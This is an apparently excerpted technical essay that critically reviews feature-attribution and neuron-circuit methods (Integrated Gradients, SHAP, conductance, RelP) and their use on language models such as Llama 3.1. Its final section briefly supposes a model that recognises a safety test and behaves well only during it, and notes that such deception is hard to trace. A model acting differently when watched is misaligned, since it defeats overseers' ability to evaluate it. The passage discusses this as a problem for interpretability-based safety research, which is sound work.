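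Specificity is the probability of answering "it rises" when that is true, and sensitivity is the probability of answering "it falls" when that is true. Each is the lowest such probability over all the models for which the answer is true. The theorem puts a limit on the two together:

specificity ≤ 1 − sensitivity

A user who ignores the scores and flips a coin gets 0.5 for both, which reaches the limit. Always answering "it falls" also reaches it, with 0 and 1. So no way of interpreting the scores can guarantee better results than guessing.

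The theorem needs two assumptions. The first is that at least some of the baseline lies more than δ from the feature's value. A pixel that is black in both the photograph and the baseline fails this assumption, but its IG score is always zero, so the score can't be used to tell how the network responds to that pixel either.

The second assumption is that the class of possible models is rich enough. Whatever the output does inside the interval, some models in the class must do the same there and continue in straight lines outside it. Large enough ReLU networks meet this requirement because they can compute any piecewise linear function. Linear models don't meet it, and their attributions do reveal how they behave.

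The proof constructs a pair of models like f and g for any question of this kind:

1. Choose any behaviour inside the interval and any score φ.
2. Build a model that depends only on feature j, behaves as chosen inside the interval and continues in a straight line towards the baseline.
3. By linearity and completeness, the score of feature j is the output at the input minus the average output over the baseline.
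4. Changing the slope of the line changes the output at the baseline, so some slope gives exactly the score φ.
5. Do this once for a rising output and once for a falling one, with the same φ. The scores are identical, so a user who answers "it falls" with probability q for one model does so for the other. Sensitivity is then at most q, and specificity is at most 1 − q.

Suppose the output equals t between 0.75 and 1.25, and the chosen score is −5. The output at the baseline must then be 6, so the output falls from 6 at t = 0 to 0.75 at t = 0.75, with a slope of −7. The feature gets a strongly negative score even though raising it would raise the output.

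The proof yields uncountably many such pairs, but it doesn't show that training often produces them. However, someone can deliberately alter a model so that its attribution maps change while its predictions stay almost the same.

### Polynomials and trained networks

For one simple class of models, Bilodeau and colleagues calculate how often the score has the wrong sign. The models have the form axⁿ − x, where a is a random number from the standard normal distribution, and the input is 1. If the nth powers of the baseline inputs average between 0.5 and 1, the score and the gradient have opposite signs for at least 28% of the models. (The proof also requires the baseline inputs themselves to average zero, a condition missing from the proposition.)

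They then tested trained networks on eight data sets. Five were tables of data on the origin of wines, credit approval, chess outcomes, proteins in bacteria and the age of abalone (a sea snail). The other three were the image sets MNIST, Fashion-MNIST and CIFAR-10. For each data set, they trained ten networks from different random seeds. The classifiers reached average accuracies between 80% and 100%.

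For each network, they took 20 test examples and asked whether raising a given feature would increase the output more than lowering it, and whether the output varies unusually strongly with that feature. To find the correct answers, they made 20 copies of each example with the feature moved by up to 10% of its range in either direction, and ran the network on them. In the images, each feature was a single pixel, and they tested a sample of ten pixels.

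The paper plots sensitivity against the false positive rate and gives no summary scores. The curves for SHAP and IG lie close to the line for random guessing in almost all the experiments. Gradients, SmoothGrad and LIME did much better than guessing on some of the tabular datasets, but on images every method did about as well as guessing. IG generally did worse with a baseline of zeros (the mean of the rescaled tabular data) than with every feature set to its minimum.

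The results on tabular data are stronger evidence against SHAP and IG than the results on images, because a simpler method sometimes found the answer on tabular data. On images the gradient failed too, which may have more to do with the questions asked than with the methods. Changing one pixel by 10% of its range usually has a tiny effect on the output, and few people need to know the direction of that effect. With smaller changes, rounding sometimes left the output unchanged.

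### Running the model near the input

Someone who wants to know what a model does near an input can run it there. Bilodeau and colleagues work out how many runs this takes when the question is whether the output stays at zero or reaches at least ε somewhere within a distance δ. They assume that the output's slope never exceeds L. An output that reaches ε must then stay above zero for a distance of ε/L on either side. If the user tries n random values and reports an effect when any output is above zero, specificity is 1 and

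sensitivity = 1 − (1 − 2ε/(Lδ))ⁿ

With L = 1, ε = 0.01 and δ = 0.05, each run has a 40% chance of landing where the output is above zero, so five runs detect the effect 92% of the time. The number of runs needed rises steeply when several features can move at once. For ten features, the chance per run is 0.4¹⁰, about one in 10,000, and the paper estimates that roughly 20,000 runs give a sensitivity above 90%.

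That estimate is too low for the worst case, because the formula assumes the output peaks well inside the region searched. If it peaks in a corner, the chance per run is 0.2¹⁰, and reaching 90% sensitivity takes about 22 million runs.

Most practical questions don't require such a search. Checking whether a classifier reacts to a watermark takes only two runs per photograph.

### Questions that the scores do answer

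A score of 1 correctly measures how much the output changed between the baseline and the input for both f and g. The theorem applies when someone uses that score to infer how the output responds to changes near the input. Even then, it concerns the worst case over a rich class of models, so the scores may still be a useful guide for the models that training tends to produce. The experiments give some reason to doubt this, at least for small changes to one feature.

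For infinitesimal changes, a plain gradient gives the right answer, 1 for f and −1 for g. Bilodeau and colleagues prove that the gradient can reliably show whether a small enough change matters, while complete and linear methods can't guarantee more than guessing. How small is small enough depends on the model. (Their proposition uses one distance for all models, which works only if the gradient can't change too quickly. At t = 0, the function 100t² has a gradient of zero, just as a constant does, but it rises by 1 within a distance of 0.1.)

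Moving the baseline closer to the input also helps. With a baseline of 0.9, IG gives f a score of 0.1 and g a score of −0.1, which distinguishes them. The first assumption excludes this case because the baseline lies inside the interval the user is asking about. So for questions about small changes, part of the problem is the common use of a distant baseline, such as a black image.

One of the paper's own examples fits the theorem less well, because the theorem assumes features that vary continuously, while a cancer trial either applies an eligibility criterion or drops it. Liu and colleagues studied these criteria and took Shapley values near zero to mean that a criterion had no effect on the hazard ratio, a measure of patients' survival. A value near zero can still hide an effect here, but for a different reason. A criterion may raise the ratio when combined with some criteria and lower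 it when combined with others, so that its average effect is about zero.

The theorem is about methods that are both complete and linear, as IG and SHAP are. *The Attribution Impossibility* (Caraker, Arnold and Rhoads, 2026) misdescribes it as a proof that these two properties can't coexist. Sarpong and Commey also misdescribe it, saying that no attribution method can satisfy a small set of reasonable requirements and that disagreement between methods is therefore mathematically unavoidable. The theorem doesn't imply disagreement, since all complete methods agree about f and g, and none of them can distinguish the two.

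### A similar limit for conductance

Bilodeau and colleagues don't discuss hidden units, but their argument seems to carry over to conductance if we treat a hidden layer as the input to the rest of the network.

Suppose the layers above a hidden layer compute a sum of separate functions, one for each unit in that layer. A unit's conductance is then the change in its function's value from the baseline to the input, whatever path the unit's activation takes in between. If the activation rises from 0 to 1, the conductance is 1 whether the layers above apply f or g to it. Raising the activation further would increase the output with f and lower it with g. The high conductance of filter 757 for meerkats therefore doesn't show that a slightly stronger response from that filter would increase GoogLeNet's confidence that the image shows a meerkat.

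Setting the unit back to 0 lowers the output by 1 in both networks, as its conductance predicts. The limit therefore matters most for small adjustments to a unit and less for removing it, although backup units can make the prediction about removal wrong too. A full proof would also need assumptions about the hidden layer, because the layers below restrict which combinations of values its units can take.

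### When methods disagree

Attribution methods often disagree in practice, although the theorem doesn't imply that they will. For *The Disagreement Problem in Explainable Machine Learning* (2022), Krishna, Han and colleagues interviewed 25 data scientists who used attribution methods at work. Of these, 22 almost always applied several methods to the same prediction, and 21 had often seen them disagree. They mostly looked at the top features, their order and their signs. All but one thought the attribution values were not comparable between methods.

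The researchers turned these concerns into six measures. Feature agreement, for example, is the share of the top k features that two explanations have in common. Signed rank agreement counts only the shared features that also have the same rank and sign. The researchers used the six measures to compare LIME, KernelSHAP, gradients, gradient times input, SmoothGrad and IG on data about criminal defendants, loan applicants, news articles and photographs.

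On the defendant data, which had seven features, gradients agreed strongly with SmoothGrad, and gradient times input agreed strongly with IG, but methods from different pairs disagreed strongly. Much of this follows from the formulas, since only gradient times input and IG multiply the gradient by the feature's value or its difference from the baseline. Some of the disagreement therefore arises because the methods measure different quantities. For model g, the gradient is −1 and the IG score is 1, and both are correct.

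On news articles, most pairs of methods gave the same rank to fewer than a tenth of the top 11 words. On photographs, agreement depended on whether the methods scored segments or single pixels. The rank correlation was 0.90 between LIME and KernelSHAP, which scored whole segments, and 0.001 between IG and SmoothGrad, which scored pixels. The main text reports each data set separately and doesn't give the overall median below 0.5 that Sarpong and Commey attribute to the study.

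Krishna and colleagues also showed 25 people pairs of explanations for the same prediction and asked which they would rely on when the two disagreed. Participants chose KernelSHAP 66.7% of the time and gradient times input only 7.0%. In about a third of their reasons, they cited the method's theory or how recent it was. In another third, they said the explanation matched their intuition, which is a judgement of plausibility. Of the 14 participants who had seen such disagreements in their own work, only two suggested using a measure such as fidelity to settle them.

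*Reckoning with the Disagreement Problem* (2023) proposes making agreement between attribution methods one of the goals of training. This could spare users an arbitrary choice between methods, but agreement wouldn't show that the explanations were faithful, since methods can agree on a misleading score.

### Rankings across equally good models

Attributions can also differ because the models do. *Signal or noise?* compared networks trained to classify electrocardiograms, using the same data but different random seeds. All of them performed well, but their attribution maps had an average correlation of only 0.52. The paper treats this as a problem for implementation invariance. However, that axiom requires identical attributions only for networks that compute the same function. Equally accurate networks may compute different functions, so each map could be faithful to its own network.

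Caraker and colleagues prove a theorem about this situation for strongly correlated features. It concerns rankings of features by their overall importance, which may have three properties:

- A ranking is faithful to a model if it places features with higher attributions first.
- It is stable if it is the same for every model.
- It is complete if it decides the order of every pair of features. (This has nothing to do with attributions adding up to the change in the output.)

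The theorem assumes that for any two features in a correlated group, some model gives the first a higher attribution and another model gives the second a higher one. A complete ranking must put one of the two features first, and a stable ranking must keep the same order for both models, so a ranking that is both complete and stable is unfaithful to one of the models. The proof is short, and the more interesting question is how often the assumption holds.

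The researchers trained 50 models made of decision trees on breast cancer data, using different seeds. Two measures of the size of cell nuclei, with a correlation of 0.98, swapped places in the order of importance in 48% of comparisons between models. Of the 435 pairs of features, 162 swapped in more than 10% of comparisons. That number fell to 102 when all the models used the same patients, so some of the swaps came from differences in the data.

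For neural networks, 380 pairs swapped that often. KernelSHAP estimates its scores from random samples, so the researchers also recomputed the scores of a single network 20 times. Only 47 pairs then swapped in more than 10% of comparisons, which suggests that most of the instability came from differences between the networks.

The ranking of two strongly correlated features is unstable only if they are also similarly important. In loan data from Lending Club, borrowers' ages and the lengths of their credit histories had a correlation of 0.86, but age mattered about three times as much and always ranked higher. None of the correlated pairs in that data set had an unstable ranking. The abstract's claim that ranking correlated pairs "reduces to a coin flip" is therefore too broad.

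Caraker and colleagues recommend averaging the attributions of at least 25 models, which they say reduces swaps to below 1%. On the breast cancer data, however, the two measures of nuclear size swapped in 29.8% of comparisons between averages of 25 models. The rate was zero for averages of 50, but only 50 models were available, so those averages were probably all the same.

An average also combines several models, when a decision usually comes from only one. In a simulation of 6,602 rejected loan applications, the main reason for rejection changed for 43.2% of the applicants depending on which of 25 models was used. If a lender used only one of them, an average over all 25 would mostly reflect the 24 that had no part in the decision.

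## Finding the neurons behind verb agreement in a language model

The most direct way to check a score that is supposed to describe a particular model is to change that model's units and see whether its behaviour changes as the score predicts. Language models suit this test because researchers can write two sentences that differ in one respect and look for the units that carry the difference. After "The secretaries near the cars", for example, a model should continue with "have" and not "has", because the verb has to agree with "secretaries", four words back, and not with the nearest noun.

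In *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis*, Arora, Wu and colleagues (2026) looked for the neurons that make this choice in Llama 3.1 8B, an open language model from Meta with about eight billion parameters. Llama is a transformer, a stack of 32 blocks. In each block, attention first moves information between words, then a small network called an MLP processes each word separately. The MLP computes 14,336 values, which are the neurons in this study, and combines them into a shorter list of outputs. Both stages add their results to a running total, the residual stream, which carries information from block to block.

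### Sentence pairs and circuits

The sentences come from four templates. The simplest gives "The parents", and the others put a phrase or a clause between the subject and the verb or ask for a verb inside the clause. For each template, Arora and colleagues used 300 pairs of sentences to find neurons and 40 other pairs to test them. The second sentence of a pair changes the number of the subject, so the partner of "The secretaries near the cars" is "The secretary near the cars", which needs "has". (The paper's table of examples prints the plural sentence twice.) The quantity to explain is

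m = logit of "have" − logit of "has"

They ranked the neurons by their average attribution over the training pairs and kept the top k as the circuit. A neuron counts separately at each word position, so it can enter the circuit more than once. To test the circuit, they used mean ablation, which fixes every neuron outside the circuit at its average value over the data set. Two measures compare the result with the whole model:

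circuit faithfulness = [m(C) − m(∅)] / [m(M) − m(∅)]

circuit completeness = [m(M∖C) − m(∅)] / [m(M) − m(∅)]

Each m is an average over the test sentences. M is the whole model, C is the model with only the circuit active, M∖C is the model with only the circuit ablated, and ∅ is the model with every neuron set to its average. A perfect circuit has a circuit faithfulness of 1 and a circuit completeness of 0. Circuit completeness is unrelated to the completeness of attributions, which means that they add up to the change in the output.

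Suppose m is 5 for the whole model and 1 with every neuron set to its average. If the circuit alone gives an m of 4.6, its faithfulness is (4.6 − 1)/(5 − 1) = 0.9. If ablating the circuit lowers m to 1.4, its circuit completeness is (1.4 − 1)/(5 − 1) = 0.1.

The second measure, circuit completeness, detects backup units that a circuit leaves out. In the earlier network with two interchangeable units, F = min(y1 + y2, 1), a circuit containing only y1 would have a faithfulness of 1, which is perfect. But its completeness would also be 1, the worst value, because y2 produces the whole output when y1 is removed.

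### Three ways to apply Integrated Gradients inside a model

Sundararajan and colleagues defined Integrated Gradients (IG) for inputs only, and later researchers extended it to hidden units in different ways. Conductance follows the input along its straight line and, at each step, multiplies the output's gradient for a unit by the change in that unit. Hanna and colleagues proposed a close relative in 2024, which Arora and colleagues call IG-inputs. It follows the same line but averages the gradient first and multiplies by the unit's total change at the end:

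IG-inputs(y) = [y(x) − y(x′)] × average of ∂F/∂y along the line

This is internal influence multiplied by the change in the unit's value. IG-activations, from Marks and colleagues (2025), moves the unit itself in a straight line from its old value to its new one while holding the input fixed, and averages the gradient along that line.

The first two methods give different answers when a unit's value changes at an uneven rate. Suppose the unit's value is y = x², the output is F = min(y, 0.25), and x goes from 0 to 1. The output rises from 0 to 0.25, and the gradient of F with respect to y is 1 until y reaches 0.25 and 0 after that.

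| Method | Calculation | Score of y |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Conductance | sum of 1 × (change in y) while x goes from 0 to 0.5 | 0.25 |
| IG-inputs | total change in y (1) × average gradient over x (0.5) | 0.5 |
| IG-activations | total change in y (1) × average gradient over y (0.25) | 0.25 |

The gradient is 1 for half of the input's path, but y covers only a quarter of its range in that half. IG-inputs ignores this and gives y twice the true change in the output. (The paper's appendix prints a sum where the average belongs. That multiplies every score by the number of steps and leaves the ranking alone.)

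IG-activations is right here because y is the only unit. With many neurons, the score depends on whether they move one at a time or together. Arora and colleagues write the formula for one neuron that moves while the rest of the model responds to the original sentence, so the integral equals the exact effect of resetting that neuron. But they report only ten backward passes for IG, and Llama has about 459,000 neurons, so many neurons presumably move at once. If a whole layer moves together, the path is the straight line through the hidden layer that Dhamdhere and colleagues rejected.

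In a transformer, the conductances of one layer's neurons may not add up to the change in the output, as conductance normally guarantees, because the residual stream carries values past every MLP. The path between two text inputs also passes through points that match no word. For example, the point halfway between the embeddings of "secretary" and "secretaries" is not a word's embedding and did not appear in training.

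Arora and colleagues call conductance "arguably the most principled application of IG to internals" and regret that recent benchmarks leave it out, but they don't test it either.

### Knowledge neurons and attribution patching

Conductance still influences work on language models. In *Neuron Level Analysis of Large Language Model in Legal Domain Reasoning*, Onami, Ma and colleagues (2026) trace the "knowledge neurons" of Dai and colleagues (2022) back to it. Dai and colleagues used a similar score to find neurons that seemed to store facts, then suppressed or amplified those neurons to check. Onami and colleagues describe conductance as following a straight line through the neuron's own activation, but that is the path IG-activations uses. In their own study they used gradient times activation, which has no path, because it needs only one backward pass.

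They scored the neurons of seven open models on seven tasks, including three legal tests, and set the top-scoring 0.5% for each task to zero. Accuracy fell to almost nothing in nearly every case. Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct scored 0.02% or less on all seven tasks. Random guessing on a multiple-choice test would score much higher, so the models had probably stopped giving usable answers, which doesn't show that they had lost their legal knowledge.

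Onami and colleagues also report that suppressing random neurons left performance almost unchanged, but their table has large exceptions. On a Swiss law exam, random suppression raised the accuracy of Qwen3-8B from 14.2% to 43.6% and lowered that of Llama from 35.0% to 9.8%. In Llama, 2,055 of the 5,570 neurons chosen for each task were the same for all seven tasks. The study is good evidence that the scores identify neurons the model needs, but weaker evidence that those neurons are specific to legal reasoning.

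Attribution patching, mentioned earlier with the removal tests on GoogLeNet, compares a neuron's value on one sentence with its value on a second sentence, whereas Onami and colleagues compare it with zero. The method multiplies this difference by the gradient. *Modular Cognitive Architecture Emerges in Large Language Models* (2026) explains the two factors using the words "keys" and "key". A neuron that responds strongly to plural subjects and weakly to singular ones has a large difference, and the gradient shows whether the model's prediction depends on that neuron.

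Both factors seem to matter. *Large-scale Neuron Community Discovery Reveals Neuron-Sparse Behaviors in Language Models* (2026) compares eight ways of scoring neurons, judging each by how many prompts its groups of neurons can explain. Groups from the standard version explained 9.94% of the prompts, groups from gradients alone explained 6.31%, and shuffled groups explained 2.91%.

*Modular Cognitive Architecture Emerges in Large Language Models* takes attribution patching's good benchmark results as confirmation that it closely approximates real interventions. This conclusion is a bit too strong, because the benchmark tests whether the chosen components preserve a behaviour, which requires a good ranking of components. A method can rank components well even when its estimates are far off, so the weak estimates described earlier are compatible with a good benchmark score.

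### One backward pass with the nonlinearities frozen

Arora and colleagues got their best results from RelP, short for relevance patching, which they developed at the same time as Jafari and colleagues (2025). It has the same form as attribution patching but takes the gradient from a simplified copy of the model:

RelP(v) = [v(x) − v(x′)] × ∂m_frozen/∂v

The calculation runs as follows:

1. Run the model on the original sentence and store all its values.
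2. Treat the attention weights as constants, along with the number by which each normalisation step divides.
3. Do the same for the nonlinear part of each neuron. Llama uses SiLU(x) = x × σ(x), where σ(x) lies between 0 and 1, and RelP holds σ(x) at its current value.
4. Run one backward pass through this simplified model and multiply each neuron's gradient by the difference between its values on the two sentences.

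Freezing σ(x) replaces the local slope of SiLU with the ratio of its output to its input. DeepLIFT's Rescale rule would use the same multiplier with a baseline of zero, so RelP avoids the problem of flat regions in the same way.

Llama's MLPs need a further correction because each neuron multiplies two numbers. If the numbers are 3 and 2, their product is 6, but gradient times input gives each number a score of 6, for a total of 12. RelP halves the gradient at every such product, so each number gets 3. Without this half rule, the credit would double each time it passed through an MLP.

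Arora and colleagues prove that with the half rule and a baseline of zero, the scores add up to the output. The proof doesn't carry over to sentence pairs, because the frozen constants come from one sentence and would have different values on the other. This matters little for finding a circuit, which depends only on the ranking. They also ran every ablation on the original model, so the simplified copy affects which neurons they chose but not the measured effects of ablating them.

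### How few neurons are enough

With RelP, about 200 neurons, less than 0.05% of those in the model, were enough for nearly perfect circuit faithfulness and completeness, averaged over the four templates. IG-activations needed more neurons, and ten backward passes instead of one. RelP still did better when Arora and colleagues gave both methods only the original sentences and used zero in place of the second sentence.

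The 200 neurons supply the difference between singular and plural in sentences where the subject always stands in the same place, but they don't do everything needed to continue the sentence. Mean ablation leaves the other neurons at values typical of these sentences, and those values can already indicate that a verb comes next. Attention also keeps running, because the circuit contains only MLP neurons. The result doesn't establish how many neurons Llama needs for agreement in ordinary prose.

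Arora and colleagues also looked at what the neurons respond to, using a circuit of 500 neurons for sentences like the one about the secretaries. At the subject and the word after it, the important neurons are mostly in the middle layers and respond to the number of the noun. At "cars", just before the verb, they are in the last layers and respond to the number of the verb. One neuron in layer 17 fires on plural nouns in several languages. But many of the automatic descriptions are unhelpful; for example, the description of one neuron with a fairly high score refers to production processes in the chemical industry.

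*The Emergence and Sparsification of a Syntactic Circuit* (2026) found an even smaller circuit, of 18 neurons and some attention heads, in Pythia, a language model with about a billion parameters. The choice between RelP and IG made little difference at the top of the ranking in this model. All 18 neurons were among the top 35 by both methods, which shared 44 of their top 50.

Removing neurons shows that a model needs them. To test what they contribute, Arora and colleagues used questions such as "What is the capital of the state containing Dallas?", where Llama must get from Dallas to Texas and then from Texas to Austin. Using RelP, they found 257 neurons for this question. They chose 23 with meaningful descriptions and sorted them into six groups, such as "Texas" and "say a capital". Then they multiplied the activations of one group at a time by a chosen factor. For five of the six groups,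 this changed the model's top answer, mostly in a way that fitted the group's name. When they suppressed the "Texas" group, for example, the model named the capitals of other states.

A single neuron in the "say a capital" group could switch the answer from the capital to the state for most of 50 such questions. This is much stronger evidence than a description of what a neuron responds to, and the negation filters in the 2018 sentiment classifier were never tested this way. But Arora and colleagues picked the 23 neurons by hand and chose the factor for each group from a range of −4 to 4, which gave them several chances to get a fitting answer from each group.

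### Why the choice of units matters

Arora and colleagues got these small circuits from the neurons inside the MLP. When they used IG on the MLP's outputs instead, the circuits had to be about 100 times as large, even though the outputs are weighted sums of the neurons' values. This is probably because the individual outputs are an arbitrary way to divide up the layer.

Suppose a layer has two units, whose values go from (0, 0) to (1, 3), and that the network's output is F = y1. Their conductances are 1 and 0. Now rotate the layer's coordinates by 45 degrees:

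z1 = (y1 + y2)/√2, z2 = (y2 − y1)/√2

If the next layer computes (z1 − z2)/√2, the output is still y1 for every input. But z1 rises by 4/√2 and z2 by 2/√2, so their conductances are 2 and −1, which means that z1 raises the output by 2 and z2 lowers it by 1. In the first version of the network, one unit produced the whole increase of 1 and the other contributed nothing.

Both sets of scores are correct. Setting z1 to zero would lower the output by 2. But conductance is measured for particular units, so when the choice of units is arbitrary, the scores depend on an arbitrary choice. Attribution to pixels doesn't have this problem, because the pixels are the same whatever the network does with them.

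The neurons inside an MLP are less arbitrary because the nonlinearity acts on each of them separately. Rotating them before the nonlinearity and rotating back afterwards would generally change the function. Researchers call such units a privileged basis. (Rescaling a unit doesn't change its conductance, because if its values double, its gradient halves.) Arora and colleagues hypothesize that their circuits are so small because MLP neurons form a privileged basis. The scores are consistent with this, since a few neurons in the MLPs scored far higher than the rest.

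A privileged basis doesn't guarantee that each neuron has one meaning. One important neuron in the agreement circuit goes negative on plural subjects in English and positive on what seem to be plural forms of "can" in Spanish and Portuguese. Many neurons respond to concepts with even less in common. Researchers therefore often train a sparse autoencoder, a second network that rewrites a layer's values as a much longer list of features, only a few of which are active at a time. They hope that each feature has a single meaning. With RelP, circuits built from neurons were about as small as those built from such features. This is a good reason to try the neurons first, because researchers have to train an autoencoder separately and it reproduces the layer only approximately.

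### A benchmark without conductance

The Mechanistic Interpretability Benchmark provides a broader comparison. It tests circuits of different sizes and averages how far their faithfulness is from 1, so lower scores are better. These circuits consist of links between attention heads and whole MLPs, not of single neurons. Arora and colleagues ran RelP on the benchmark with Llama 3.1 and took the other figures from the benchmark's paper.

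| Method | Finding the recipient in a sentence | Arithmetic | Multiple choice | Science, easy | Science, hard | Average |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| RelP | 0.01 | 0.00 | 0.11 | 0.15 | 0.15 | 0.08 |
| Attribution patching (one gradient) | 0.01 | 0.01 | 0.09 | 0.11 | 0.18 | 0.08 |
| IG-inputs | 0.01 | 0.00 | 0.14 | 0.11 | 0.22 | 0.10 |
| IG-activations | 0.01 | 0.00 | 0.13 | 0.30 | 0.37 | 0.16 |
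| Random | 0.74 | 0.75 | 0.74 | 0.74 | 0.74 | 0.74 |

The paper describes RelP as the best method on the benchmark, but on average it only ties with attribution patching, and the paper reports only RelP's best-performing variant. All four methods did far better than chance. Surprisingly, both forms of IG did worse on average than a single gradient. IG follows a path to deal with saturation, so it should have done better if saturation were the main source of error. Conductance had a similarly disappointing result on handwritten digits in 2018.

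Conductance might do better than IG-inputs here, because it corrects the error in the example with y = x². The size of any improvement depends on how unevenly the components move along the path, which the benchmark doesn't measure. I know of no later comparison on language models that includes conductance, though one may exist. In *Layer-wise Target Propagation*, Jantsch, Koh and colleagues (2026) tested several methods, including attribution patching and a new method of their own, on the attention heads and neurons of Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, but they didn't test conductance, RelP or any form of IG.

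Their test also shows how much the result depends on the measure. They kept only the highest-scoring components and recorded how much of the correct answer's probability remained. On factual sentences their method scored 123.5, where the intact model would score 100, because it left out components that lower the probability of the correct answer. Jantsch and colleagues count this as a success. But a circuit that gives the correct answer a higher probability than the full model does is not an accurate description of the model, and the benchmark above would penalise it.

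### Conductance in search engines

Conductance is still in use. *Model Specific Task Similarity for Vision Language Model Selection via Layer Conductance* (2026) uses it to help choose between models that handle both images and text. The most thorough recent application is to search engines, in *How BERT-based Cross-Encoders Model Relevance in Information Retrieval?* (Vast, Van Cooten and colleagues, 2026). The study covers three cross-encoders, which are models that read a query and a document together and score the pair for relevance. All three are based on BERT, an earlier type of language model from Google. To find the important parts, Vast and colleagues used Neuron Integrated Gradients, Shrikumar and colleagues' name for their form of conductance that takes less computation.

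A few attention heads and neurons played a key role in the relevance score. Some mattered for every kind of text, while others mattered only for subjects outside the models' training, particularly in the larger models. Many of the important heads match words between the query and the document. They link occurrences of the same word in the early and middle layers, and words with related meanings in the last layers.

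Conductance supplied only the first part of this account. Vast and colleagues say its main weakness is that it doesn't show what a neuron does, so they used attention patterns to find the matching and ablation to follow the flow of information. They chose conductance over direct interventions partly because it takes little enough computation to run on three models and many data sets. This seems a sensible way to use it, because a wrong score near the top of the list wastes some effort but the later steps may expose the error.

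### SHAP on the features of a sparse autoencoder

In *Evaluating the Causal Faithfulness of SHAP as a Candidate Attribution Method*, Xie and Al-Moubayed (2026) compared attributions with the effects of interventions. They used GPT-2 Small, a language model from 2019, and a sparse autoencoder that represents the activations of one of its layers as 32,768 features. They trained a probe, a simple classifier, on these features to predict whether a film review is positive, and used SHAP to score each feature's contribution to the probe's output. Then they increased the features one at a time in GPT-2 and measured the change in the logit of "wonderful" minus the logit of "awful".

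For 116 features and a linear probe, the size of the SHAP score had a rank correlation of 0.256 with the size of the effect. The signed score had a correlation of −0.054 with the direction of the effect, no better than chance. IG and gradient times input have the same values because all three methods coincide on a linear model. With a small neural network as the probe, SHAP's correlations were 0.279 for size and −0.157 for direction, the latter again indistinguishable from zero.

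These are poor results, but the design accounts for some of them. The scores explain the probe and the interventions test GPT-2, which may not use the features that the probe relies on. The failure on direction has an even simpler explanation. For the linear probe, the score of feature j is

wⱼ × (average activation in the test reviews − average activation in the background reviews)

where wⱼ is the feature's weight in the probe. Both sets of reviews come from the same collection, so the difference between their averages is mostly sampling noise, and its sign is close to a coin toss. Multiplying by it scrambles whatever the weight has to offer. The plain weights, without any attribution method, had a correlation of 0.410 with the direction of the effect. Scores for individual reviews also did better than the averaged ones. When Xie and Al-Moubayed removed active features from one review at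 a time, the correlation for direction was 0.144 with that review's own scores and −0.311 with the averages.

The correlation of 0.256 also needs some caution, because part of it may come from a shared dependence on scale. Xie and Al-Moubayed pushed features with larger typical activations further, and such features also tend to have more sampling noise in their averages.

They also tested the scores by changing the reviews in known ways. When they added a clause with a clear sentiment, the scores separated the features that had changed from other features fairly well (0.792, where 0.5 is chance). When they deleted the one word that carried the sentiment, the scores did barely better than chance (0.520). Zhou and colleagues found much the same with watermarks. Agreement between methods was not good evidence that they were faithful either. With the neural probe, the rank correlations between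 SHAP, IG and gradient times input ranged from 0.42 to 0.80, well above any method's correlation with the measured effects.

### What attribution can do for safety work

AI safety researchers want to know what happens inside a model because its outputs can mislead. For example, a model that recognises a safety test may behave well only during the test. *Understanding AI from the Inside*, a survey by Barez, Wu and colleagues (November 2026), concludes that attribution is useful for triage, debugging and initial auditing, but is not sufficient on its own to explain a model's internal computation.

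The survey's judgement is about attribution to inputs. It rests partly on the older finding that some maps hardly depend on the model's weights, though later work has narrowed that finding. Barez and colleagues add that the same calculations, applied to hidden units, begin to overlap with methods that study a model's mechanism. Their criterion for such a method is that it intervenes on the model, so a list of neurons with high conductance or RelP scores is still only a list of candidates. The agreement circuit became evidence about Llama when Arora and colleagues ablated everything else and the model still chose the right verb.

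Cutting 459,000 neurons down to 200 candidates spares an auditor from testing every neuron separately, which would take far longer. But the choice between "have" and "has" happens at a single word, and a second sentence isolates the difference. Barez and colleagues point out that most methods for finding circuits explain one token at a time, and that it remains hard to identify the computations behind behaviour that unfolds over many tokens. Deception usually unfolds this way, and nobody has a template with 300 matched pairs for it.
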